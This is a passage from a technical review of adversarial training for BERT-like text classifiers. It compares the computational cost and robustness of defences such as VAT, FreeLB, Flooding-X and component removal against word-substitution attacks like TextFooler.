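$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_{n-1} - \eta\, g(\theta_{n-1}) + \eta\, g\big(\theta_{n-1} - \eta\, g(\theta_{n-1})\big) \approx \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \lVert g(\theta_{n-1})\rVert^2$$

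Together, the two steps therefore shrink the gradient and move the model to a region where the loss is flat in the parameters. This derivation assumes that both steps use the same loss function, but in practice they use different batches. Sharpness-aware minimisation also looks for flat regions, but it searches for a harmful change to the weights, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*.

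Flatness in the parameters differs from smoothness around an input, and the flooding loss never compares neighbouring inputs. Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence of a link. When they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of SST-2 texts, the loss changed most smoothly for the model trained with Flooding-X. This is weak evidence about attacks, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

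The level $b$ is hard to choose because small changes to it can greatly alter the result. Flooding-X sets $b$ to the training loss at the point where the model is about to overfit. To find that point, it splits batches by label and measures the cosine between the gradients of different parts. The paper's definition treats a negative cosine as overfitting, but its discussion of the experiments places the onset where the cosine changes from negative to positive.

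Flooding-X raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.5% to 42.4% on AG News and from 10.8% to 34.9% on SST-2, with no loss of clean accuracy. TA-VAT reached 39.7% and 19.6%. Flooding needs no extra passes, and an epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds, compared with 260 for ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues did not test SMART or label-free VAT. They also trained every model for ten epochs and evaluated robustness after the last one, whereas Hua and colleagues fine-tuned for three. Ten epochs give an ordinary model more time to overfit, so the gain from flooding might be smaller after a shorter run.

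## How much computation do these methods save?

Training with a smoothness penalty takes about twice as long as ordinary training, while training with a word search takes about 20 times as long on film reviews. The penalty saves time because it shifts embeddings instead of searching over words. Leaving out the label saves no further time, since embedding training that uses labels is just as fast.

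### Counting passes

The table lists the number of forward and backward passes needed for one weight update on one labelled text. The last column gives the total as a multiple of the total for ordinary training, with a backward pass counted as two forward passes, as in Aghajanyan and colleagues. $K$ is the number of ascent steps and $Q$ is the number of queries an attack makes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost |
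| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| VAT, one power iteration | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Embedding-space training | $K+1$ | $K+1$ | $K+1$ |
| FreeLB | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ |
| Word search | $Q+2$ | 2 | $(Q+6)/3$ |

VAT uses one pair of forward and backward passes to find the direction, one for the penalty and one for the ordinary loss. This total of three matches the upper limit that Miyato and colleagues gave in 2015. Embedding-space training uses $K$ pairs for the search and one more to train on the final shift.

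Aghajanyan and colleagues count $K+1$ pairs for FreeLB, but the algorithm Zhu and colleagues published needs only $K$, because it never runs the model on the last shift it computes.

By this count, VAT takes more computation than label-based training with a single ascent step. Ordinary training already computes a gradient at the unshifted text, and the label-based method can take its direction from that gradient. VAT's divergence has a zero gradient at that point, so VAT needs an extra pair of passes to find its direction.

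The computation needed for the word search depends almost entirely on $Q$, the number of queries. Yang, Liu and He (2024) report in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that TextFooler averaged 1,533 queries against an ordinary BERT on IMDB, 372 on AG News and 162 on QNLI. Attacking every training text at every update would therefore take about 510, 130 and 56 times as much computation as ordinary training. VAT takes 3 times as much regardless of text length, so it saves the most on long texts.

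A word search also gets slower as the model becomes more robust, because the attack has to try more words. Against the most robust IMDB model that Yang and colleagues trained, TextFooler needed 2,574 queries per review.

### Measured times on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues timed four epochs of fine-tuning on one V100 graphics processor. Two of their methods add altered texts once, before training starts. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and SSMBA hides some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps.

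| Training method | IMDB, minutes | Relative | MR, minutes | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT | 79.0 | 1.0 | 38.2 | 1.0 |
| SSMBA | 112.8 | 1.4 | 46.4 | 1.2 |
| Back-translation | 210.5 | 2.7 | 66.0 | 1.7 |
| Label-based embedding training | 158.2 | 2.0 | 69.0 | 1.8 |
| Label-free smoothness penalty | 163.4 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 1.7 |
| Word search with BERT-Attack | 1,495.2 | 18.9 | 461.5 | 12.1 |
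| Word search with A2T | 1,600.5 | 20.3 | 448.5 | 11.7 |

Training with the smoothness penalty took about a tenth as long as A2T on IMDB and a seventh as long on MR, where the reviews are much shorter. Its speed was about the same as that of label-based embedding training, 3% slower on IMDB and 7% faster on MR. This is as expected, because both methods used three ascent steps and also trained on the original text, so each needs five pairs of passes.

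In the paper's table, the embedding methods are slower than standard BERT by factors of 2.0 and 2.1 on IMDB and 1.7 and 1.8 on MR. The paper's description of them as "around 1.5 times slower" is therefore too low. The paper attributes the slowdown to one additional backward pass, but a three-step search needs more than one.

A more puzzling question is why the factor is only 2 when the count gives 5. A large fixed cost, such as loading data, would explain it. Suppose that a run takes a fixed time $a$ plus a time $b$ for each pair of passes. On IMDB, with 161 minutes as the average for the two embedding methods,

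$$a + b = 79, \qquad a + 5b \approx 161$$

which gives $b \approx 20$ and $a \approx 59$ minutes. About three quarters of the ordinary run would then have nothing to do with the passes. That seems like a lot, but the paper's limitations section says that the experiments used BERT-small, and fixed costs weigh more heavily with a small model. With a larger model, the embedding methods could come closer to the factor of 5.

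The count is too low for A2T. Attacking 20% of the texts before three of the four epochs would make the whole run take only about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, even if every attack used all 200 queries that Yoo and Qi allow. The measured factor was 20. Failed attacks, which A2T replaces with new ones, probably explain much of the gap. The count also leaves out the time spent on similarity checks.

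The tenfold saving is therefore relative to an attack method that already greatly reduces computation. If A2T had to produce an adversarial example for every training text, its attacks would take about five times as long, and the smoothness penalty would be nearly 50 times faster by comparison.

### How far the ratios vary

Two other studies timed defences on MRPC, both on a single RTX 4090 graphics processor. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues) used BERT-base, and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) used RoBERTa-base. Values in the table are relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which is set to 1. PGD (projected gradient descent) is label-based embedding training with several ascent steps.

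| Method | Pass count, 5 steps | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 6 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| FreeLB | 5 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| TA-VAT | – | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Flooding-X | 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The two models have nearly the same architecture, and both studies gave PGD five ascent steps. But PGD's factor is three times as high in one study as in the other, and the pass count lies between the two factors. Wang and Lin also measured a factor of 6.3 for PGD on SST-2 and 4.1 on SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. Batch sizes and details of the code may affect the factor as much as the number of passes does.

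A simpler explanation for TA-VAT's figures is that Wang and Lin ran it with five steps, while the BERT-base study used five steps for PGD and FreeLB but left TA-VAT at its default.

The ranking of the methods by training time is more reliable than the ratios. Label smoothing and flooding add at most about 30% to training time in both studies, FreeLB takes two to three times as long as ordinary training, and PGD takes longer still. Neither study timed label-free VAT. Pereira and colleagues put the training time of VAT with one ascent step at roughly twice that of standard training, somewhat below the count of 3.

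### Fewer steps, more epochs

Taking fewer steps reduces the computation needed for the search. Yang and colleagues compared the shifts from one-step and multi-step searches on 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that more than 90% of the entries had the same sign. The extra steps therefore do little to change the shift's direction.

Yang and colleagues' method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), takes one step, starting in the direction of the shift it found for the same text in the previous epoch. It needs two backward passes per text, compared with six for a five-step search. They used the saving to train for longer, comparing 30 epochs of FAT with 10 epochs of five-step training, so that both used 60 backward passes per text. The FAT models withstood word-substitution attacks better, but the five-step figures came from the Flooding-X paper rather than a new run.

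A variant reuses each stored shift for several epochs. If it computes a new shift every $I$ epochs, one epoch in $I$ takes two backward passes per text and the others take one. Relative to FAT, the cost is

$$\frac{2 + (I-1)}{2I} = \frac{I+1}{2I}$$

or three quarters for $I=2$ and two thirds for $I=3$.

But long training removes much of the embedding methods' advantage over a word search. Yang and colleagues report that five-step training of BERT-base on IMDB takes about two hours per epoch on one TITAN RTX GPU. Ten epochs therefore take about 20 hours, and 30 epochs of FAT should take about as long. The whole A2T run of Altinisik and colleagues took 27 hours. The hardware and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but embedding methods need only a tenth of the computation if a short run is enough, and not otherwise.

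The search still accounts for much of the computation in training newer models. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step search takes about two thirds of it for classifiers built on large language models.

### Tuning and testing

Run times usually cover a single training run with settings already chosen. VAT has two main settings, the radius and the penalty weight, and trying ten combinations takes ten runs. With the IMDB timings above, that is 1,634 minutes, slightly more than one A2T run, though A2T also has settings to tune.

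Yang and colleagues tried seven values for the radius between 0.1 and 1.0. Robustness was best at 0.2 and fell significantly at larger values, while clean accuracy stayed almost constant up to 0.4. Someone who tuned the radius on clean accuracy alone could easily have chosen 0.4 and lost some robustness.

Tuning for robustness requires attacking the model after every trial run. Yang and colleagues tested on 800 texts per dataset. Attacking that many IMDB reviews with TextFooler takes about 1.2 million forward passes, as much computation as 16 epochs of ordinary training on 25,000 reviews. For a model that trains in four epochs, testing one setting can therefore take more computation than training. A smoothness penalty avoids searching for word substitutions during training, but choosing its radius by robustness requires that search for every radius tried.

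### Memory and unlabelled text

Aghajanyan and colleagues also criticise SMART and FreeLB for using more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. The increase depends on how many passes must be held in memory at once, because backpropagation keeps a pass's intermediate results until the matching backward pass is done. VAT treats the clean output as a constant, so it can finish one pass before starting the next, and its peak memory need not be much higher than usual. FreeLB can also run its steps one at a time. SMART and R3F send gradients through the clean and shifted outputs together, which roughly doubles the memory for intermediate results. SMART's proximal term adds a second copy of the weights, about 440 megabytes for BERT-base, and another forward pass.

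Storing shifts between epochs can take a lot of space. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, which average 268 words by Yang and colleagues' count. At 768 numbers per word and four bytes per number, storing one shift for every review takes about 20 gigabytes. FAT needs only the signs of these numbers, which fit into less than one gigabyte, but the variant that reuses shifts needs the full numbers. TA-VAT keeps one shift per vocabulary entry, which takes about 90 megabytes for BERT.

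Each unlabelled text adds three forward and two backward passes, because it has no ordinary loss. One VAT epoch on 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled IMDB reviews takes almost eight times as much computation as an ordinary epoch on the labelled reviews alone.

None of these methods slows the finished model down, because the penalty and the search are used only during training. Some rival defences make predictions slower. In the BERT-base study, an ensemble-based defence called DNE tripled the time per prediction and took 2.5 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning.

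### Reusing attack texts

Comparisons of single training runs overstate the computation that word searches need, because the altered texts can be reused across many training runs and models, whereas a shift of the embeddings is tied to one model's embeddings.

The timings of Altinisik and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when reusing adversarial examples takes less time than the smoothness penalty. If their A2T run followed the published schedule, it attacked the training set three times, and each round took about 8.4 hours. If a team runs one round, stores the adversarial examples, and adds them to the training set in every later run, each run takes about 95 minutes plus its share of the 8.4 hours. From the eighth run on, the average is below the 163 minutes of the smoothness penalty. A team that tunes many settings or trains several models could easily reach eight runs.

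However, stored adversarial texts become less useful as the model learns to classify them correctly. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews on which A2T had fooled an ordinary BERT, and a BERT trained with A2T classified 94.6% of them correctly. Such a model has little left to learn from the old examples, although new attacks on it can still succeed. The figure was only 56.4% on SNLI, so old examples stay useful for longer on some tasks. Wang, Xiao and colleagues added up to four stored adversarial examples per training text on SST-2 and found the gain levelled off at around three or four.

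Word and character searches are also getting faster. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) introduces LEAF, a method for training the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With one edit allowed per sentence, LEAF attacks a batch of 128 sentences in 1.83 or 3.23 seconds, depending on its settings, while an earlier attack, Charmer, takes between 15.17 and 118.19 seconds. LEAF's faster setting takes about 14 milliseconds per sentence, but finding a single edit to a short sentence is much easier than searching for changes to up to a tenth of the words in a film review.

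## How well do the trained models resist known attacks?

Training on shifted embeddings usually makes a model harder to attack, but on most datasets more than half of the word-substitution attacks still succeed. Most of the evidence comes from methods that use the label to find the shift, such as PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT, and not from VAT itself. In the two comparisons that test a label-free penalty on its own, the penalty made models trained on long film reviews easier to attack overall.

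### Label-based methods under common limits

Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. The benchmark limited the synonyms, changed words and queries that attacks could use. Defences that needed a synonym list used a different one from the attacker's. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with clean accuracy measured on the whole test set. The last row is a form of full adversarial training that adds attack texts to the training set.

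| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| Added attack texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |

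Under TextFooler, adding attack texts to the training data raises accuracy on AG News by 19.5 points, compared with 12.5 for FreeLB, but on IMDB it raises accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 19.1 for FreeLB. The pattern is the same under TextBugger. Under BERT-Attack, adding attack texts no longer leads on AG News either, although the differences between the top three methods there are within sampling error.

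The reversal probably has to do with length. IMDB reviews average 208 words in this benchmark and AG News items average 44, so a fixed number of attack texts covers a much smaller share of the possible rewrites of a review. Shifting the embeddings affects every word at once, so it doesn't have this problem. Adding attack texts also requires the defender to know the attack in advance, which is often not the case.

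The models rank differently by number of queries. On IMDB, TextFooler made an average of 837 queries per review against the model trained on attack texts, 605 against FreeLB and 488 against ordinary BERT. Attacks still succeed more often against the model trained on attack texts than against FreeLB.

None of these models is robust in absolute terms. TextFooler still succeeds in about two thirds of its attempts against FreeLB on both datasets. A variant of FreeLB that searches a larger region did best in the benchmark, with 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB. SAFER, a defence that averages predictions over randomly altered copies of a text, reached 39.5% on IMDB but needs 16 copies for each prediction.

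### The label-free penalty on its own

Altinisik and colleagues compared the label-free smoothness penalty with label-based embedding training and word searches. They fine-tuned BERT on MR and IMDB and ran four attacks: TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, which evolves a population of rewrites. Both embedding methods used a radius of 0.003. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better.

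| Training method | MR, TextFooler | MR, A2T | MR, average of four | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, A2T | IMDB, average of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary BERT | 82.1 | 33.8 | 62.0 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| Label-free penalty | 88.6 | 22.3 | 61.5 | 91.5 | 56.9 | 71.4 |
| Label-based embedding training | 87.8 | 20.9 | 60.5 | 94.7 | 43.0 | 66.2 |
| Word search with A2T | 77.9 | 27.6 | 56.1 | 86.5 | 51.1 | 59.5 |
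| A2T, substitutes from a language model | 79.7 | 30.8 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| Word search with BERT-Attack | 79.3 | 26.5 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 49.4 | 52.6 |
| Back-translation | 72.8 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 45.9 | 36.4 | 41.6 |

Altinisik and colleagues define the success rate as successful attacks divided by samples. They probably count only texts that the model first classified correctly, because the 88.6% success rate in the table is higher than that model's clean accuracy of 86.49%. If so, the penalty lowered accuracy under TextFooler from about 15% to 10% on MR and from about 18% to 8% on IMDB.

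The penalty cut the A2T attack's success rate on MR from 33.8% to 22.3%, a larger drop than training on A2T's own rewrites produced. A2T's tight limits probably keep its rewrites closer to the original text, where the penalty acts. A2T also ranks words by their gradients, and a smoother model may give it less useful gradients. The gain on IMDB was only 2.6 points, and PSO's success rate there rose from 46.4% to 70.8%.

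The penalty barely changed the four attacks' average success rate on MR and raised it by 7.6 points on IMDB. The three word searches lowered the average by 5 to 6 points on MR and by 4 to 15 points on IMDB, although training with A2T made the IMDB model more vulnerable to TextFooler.

Back-translation did best on IMDB, although it involves no attack. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that this is because long reviews produce good and varied translations. Back-translation took only about 30% longer than the penalty, so it is a serious alternative on long texts.

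The penalty doesn't use labels, so noisy labels are an unconvincing explanation for its poor results. Altinisik and colleagues offer this explanation because opinions are rarely just positive or negative. But label noise should do more damage to the label-based method, and attacks on that method had a lower average success rate on both datasets. The radius of 0.003 is also smaller than the 0.01 that Li and colleagues call very small. That could explain why the penalty did not help, but not why it made some attacks more successful. The table doesn't show how much results varied over repeated runs, so chance may account for part of the rise.

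*Virtual Data Augmentation* provides the second test of a label-free penalty, using SMART's smoothness penalty alone. The penalty raised accuracy under BERT-Attack on AG News but cut it by 20 points on IMDB, where the attack also needed fewer queries (611, compared with 955 for ordinary BERT). The accuracy differences on the other four datasets are small enough to be chance.

Both comparisons found harm on IMDB, even though they used different code and different attacks. But label-based methods also did badly on IMDB in these two studies, whereas they did well there in the benchmark of Li and colleagues. The clearest case is FreeLB under BERT-Attack on IMDB, which lowered accuracy from 31.0% to 13.7% in the virtual data augmentation experiments but raised it from 5.8% to 21.7% in the benchmark. The starting accuracies, which are for ordinary BERT, also differ by about 25 points.

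Tuning may explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues tuned all their settings on development data. Altinisik and colleagues set the radius at 0.003, and the virtual data augmentation experiments used SMART's published suggestions. The two label-free results are therefore evidence against the penalty at very small radii, but we can conclude little from them about a penalty tuned to resist attacks.

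### Accuracy on unaltered and unfamiliar texts

The case for embedding methods is stronger on clean accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues tested each model on its own dataset and on Yelp business reviews, which were not in its training data.

| Training method | Trained on IMDB, tested on IMDB | Trained on IMDB, tested on Yelp | Trained on MR, tested on MR | Trained on MR, tested on Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
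| Ordinary BERT | 93.49% | 91.24% | 85.27% | 87.06% |
| Label-free penalty | 93.24% | 92.09% | 86.49% | 81.80% |
| Label-based embedding training | 93.80% | 92.11% | 86.59% | 88.16% |
| Word search with A2T | 92.59% | 89.97% | 83.58% | 83.62% |
| Word search with BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 90.04% | 84.61% | 80.41% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 84.96% | 87.77% |

Label-based embedding training improved all four scores, while the two word searches lowered them all. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some rewrites change the meaning of the original, so the model learns from wrong labels.

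The label-free penalty improved accuracy on MR by 1.2 points, but the same model lost 5.3 points on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that embedding methods generalise best, which holds for the label-based method but not for this model. MR consists of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and VAT alone also raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes snippets in 2016. The 2016 model used unlabelled reviews from another website, and this one was tested on Yelp reviews. Both failures therefore involved very short training texts and reviews from a different source, but two cases are too few to establish the cause.

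Other studies also found that embedding methods reduce clean accuracy little, if at all. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT raised it by 0.2 to 0.3 points on AG News and by about one point on IMDB. In the virtual data augmentation experiments, BERT trained with SMART's penalty was at least as accurate as ordinary BERT on clean texts in all six datasets. These included IMDB, where the penalty did so much harm under attack, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed that harm.

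Altinisik and colleagues examined the networks' neurons to find out why accuracy improves. They fine-tuned models to label parts of speech, picked out the neurons most associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activate those neurons belong to that part of speech. Across the eight labels they report, 46% of the words matched for ordinary BERT, 53% with the label-free penalty and 66% with label-based training. They interpret this as a sign of more specialised neurons. The evidence is thin, because each word list has only 5 to 18 entries and the results vary a lot between labels. For past-tense verbs, the match fell from five out of five words to none with both methods.

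### Full test sets and a competitor without a search

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues attacked every text in the test sets of six datasets, because a sample of 1,000 texts leaves some uncertainty. They used the default settings of the TextAttack library instead of the benchmark's limits. The table gives BERT-base's percentage accuracy under TextFooler. SUBJ asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, CR contains customer reviews, and SICK asks how the meanings of two sentences are related.

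| Training method | SST-2 | SUBJ | CR | MR | MRPC | SICK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6.3 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 20.8 |
| PGD | 12.6 | 46.9 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 37.2 |
| FreeLB | 10.8 | 44.4 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 28.1 |
| TA-VAT | 12.2 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
| Flooding-X | 4.1 | 24.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 18.1 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 15.4 | 4.1 | 29.2 |
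| Component removal | 30.4 | 67.9 | 37.2 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 38.7 |

The three embedding methods improve on ordinary training by 2 to 25 points on every dataset, but accuracy under attack remains below 16% on four of them. Adversarial label smoothing, which needs no search, does better than all three on SST-2 and MR but worse than PGD and TA-VAT on the other four datasets.

In tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, Flooding-X did worse than ordinary training on four datasets, although its creators had reported a large gain on SST-2. The creators trained for ten epochs and Wang, Xiao and colleagues for four, which supports the suspicion that much of the original gain depended on the longer training.

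Component removal is the researchers' own method, which they call PURE. It changes the last step of the network instead of the loss. BERT's last layer produces one vector per token, and these form the rows of a matrix $X$. The method finds the unit vector $v_1$ along which the rows have the largest total squared length, and removes that direction from every row:

$$X \leftarrow X - X v_1 v_1^{\top}$$

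Suppose a text has two tokens with vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Then $v_1 = (1, 0)$, and the new vectors are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. This removes the part the tokens share and keeps the difference between them. A form of self-attention without trainable weights then combines the tokens, and the model averages the result into one vector for the whole text. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual.

The researchers hypothesise that attackers exploit the dominant direction, and that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots. In their ablations on SST-2 under TextFooler, however, removing the component without the extra attention step gave 10.3%, no better than PGD. The attention step alone gave 16.1%, and both together gave 30.4%.

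The way the program computes $v_1$ also matters. The researchers use a fast randomised method that gives a slightly different answer each time. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where ordinary BERT scores 2.3%. The researchers suggest that unpredictable outputs make it harder to construct an attack. If that is right, part of the gain comes from disrupting the attacker's search rather than from a more stable model. The exact version also lost 6 points of clean accuracy on MRPC, so it may simply have trained badly.

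Removing components reduces clean accuracy by anywhere from 0 points on MR to 3.5 points on CR. The defence also works less well on Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. On SST-2, removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but did not help against TextBugger or PWWS. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%.

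On SST-2, component removal also did better than any of the models that Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained on stored attack texts, as measured by average accuracy loss over three attacks. For short texts and BERT-like models, then, component removal outperformed both embedding training and training on stored attack texts, and it adds about 20% to training time.

### Do the gains carry over to other encoders?

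Most of the results above come from BERT. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin tested four encoders on SST-2, MR, MRPC and SciTail, a set of sentence pairs for judging entailment. They attacked the full test sets with default settings. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler, averaged over the four datasets. DeBERTa is the 184-million-parameter version, and BGE-M3 is a 2024 text-embedding model.

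| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 14.3 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 15.4 |
| PGD | 20.4 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| FreeLB | 18.4 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| TA-VAT | 20.0 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Flooding-X | 18.5 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Label smoothing | 20.0 | 21.8 | 24.2 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 20.8 | 23.8 | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 42.6 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

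The embedding methods raise BERT's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but they add at most 2.5 points on the other three encoders, and PGD lowers DeBERTa's accuracy. Wang and Lin used five ascent steps and the same radius for every encoder. Embeddings differ in length between models, so settings that suit BERT may not suit the others. Label smoothing raises accuracy by 4 to 8 points on every encoder.

Temperature scaling gives by far the best results. It divides the model's scores by 10 before the softmax during training. For a two-label model to give the correct label a probability of 99%, the gap between its two scores has to be about 4.6 in ordinary training and 46 with the division. Wang and Lin attribute the gains to better calibrated confidence. But if the finished model applies an ordinary softmax to such large gaps, its top probability is so close to 1 that deleting a word hardly changes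 it. TextFooler could then fail to identify the important words even if the model is no more stable.

Label smoothing lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT on SST-2 from about 93% to 87% here. This agrees fairly well with earlier work by Yang and colleagues, who found a drop from 96.4% to 88.9%.

Other figures agree less well, even between the two papers that Yang Wang led. Both papers test BERT-base against TextFooler on the full SST-2 test set. Accuracy under attack for PGD is 8.7% in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* and 12.6% in the paper on component removal. For Flooding-X, it is 11.6% in the first paper and 4.1% in the second, so Flooding-X does better than ordinary training in one and worse in the other. A gap of a few points between two defences is therefore weak evidence that one is better, even when the test set is large enough to rule out sampling error.

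### Penalties that bound the derivatives

Some recent smoothness penalties work without perturbing the input during training. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute an upper bound on how steeply a layer can respond to its input. If $F_i$ is one of the layer's outputs and $x_j$ one of its inputs, they look for numbers $M_{ij}$ such that, for every possible input,

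$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad |F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

The penalty is the sum of all the $M_{ij}$. VAT penalises the worst direction at each training text, while this method penalises steepness in every direction and at every input, including inputs that no text produces.

The penalty works well on small networks. An ordinary convolutional network trained on IMDB classified 89.7% of clean reviews correctly, but only 0.6% under the PWWS attack. With the penalty, it reached 90.2% on clean reviews and 76.3% under PWWS. An older method that carries bounds through the whole network reached 75.9% under PWWS, but only 81.7% on clean reviews. Bouri and Saoud attacked 1,000 texts and let the attacks choose from different synonym sources.

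Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for BERT on IMDB, compared with 84.4% for the next best defence in their table. The comparison isn't controlled, because most of the other figures match those of Li and colleagues, who limited the attacker and sampled 1,000 reviews. Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings and sampled 500. They derive bounds for convolutional, LSTM and state-space layers, and use BERT to supply the inputs to such layers. The bounds don't cover BERT's own layers, where a changed word first takes effect, so they can't explain why almost no attack succeeds.

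Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a second penalty, on curvature, meaning how quickly the steepness can change. They argue that swapping a word moves its embedding far enough for curvature to matter, especially when an attack combines several swaps. They report gains of up to 23.4 points over the first-order penalty.

Those gains depend on how accuracy under attack is calculated. Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the model has already classified correctly, so their accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy. The figures for the first-order penalty are the same as in the 2025 paper, which appears to count all sampled texts. Multiplying the new figures by clean accuracy makes the two sets comparable. The table includes this adjustment for PWWS, with all values in per cent. Yahoo is a set of questions sorted into ten topics.

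| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, both penalties | Under PWWS, as reported | Under PWWS, all texts | First-order penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 88.4 | 86.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Convolutional network, Yahoo | 63.3 | 88.6 | 56.1 | 66.2 |
| LSTM, Yahoo | 66.4 | 88.0 | 58.4 | 67.0 |

On this count, the curvature penalty makes all four models less accurate under attack. If the 2025 figures also left out misclassified texts, the penalty would still be ahead in three of the four cases. It clearly lowers the convolutional network's clean accuracy, by about 10 points on each dataset compared with ordinary training.

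In Bouri and colleagues' results on Yahoo, 90.7% of texts survived the PSO attack. They call this figure "certified robust accuracy", but a stronger attack could lower it, whereas a certificate would guarantee that no allowed substitution changes the prediction.

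## Why does smoothness around an embedding not stop word changes?

Smoothness training makes a model stable under small shifts of the embeddings, but replacing a word moves its embedding much further than the radius usually used in training. Enlarging the radius helps up to a point, after which the region also includes words with other meanings and the longer search uses much of the computation that the method was meant to save.

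### How far apart are two words?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The median was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart, so replacing any token with another changes at least one coordinate by 0.030 or more. SMART limits the change in each coordinate to 0.00001, which is 3,000 times smaller. The comparison is rough because SMART's experiments used larger models.

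In *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Wang and He (2022) report an average distance of 1.48 between two words in BERT-base's embedding space. That is about 150 times a common radius for label-based training, 0.01, which all the words of a text share. Synonyms probably lie closer together than random pairs of words, but even at a fifth of the average distance, a single swap would be about 30 times the radius.

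*InfoBERT* (2020) defines an adversarial text as one in which no word's embedding has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, because most attacks limit the distance between a word and its substitute. However, attacks often measure that distance in a separate set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of at least $c$ means a distance of at most $\sqrt{2-2c}$, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out. A minimum similarity of 0.875 therefore allows a distance of up to 0.5. That limit does not bound the distance between the two words in BERT's own embeddings, which are the model's input, so the distance there may exceed $\varepsilon$.

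### Several swaps, insertions and paraphrases

An attacker can also change many words at once. Swaps at different positions change different parts of the text's long vector, so $k$ swaps of length $d$ add up to a shift of length

$$\sqrt{d^2 + d^2 + \dots + d^2} = d\sqrt{k}$$

The benchmark of Li and colleagues lets an attack change 30% of the words in an AG News item, or about 13 of 44. At the average distance of 1.48, the total shift is about 5.3.

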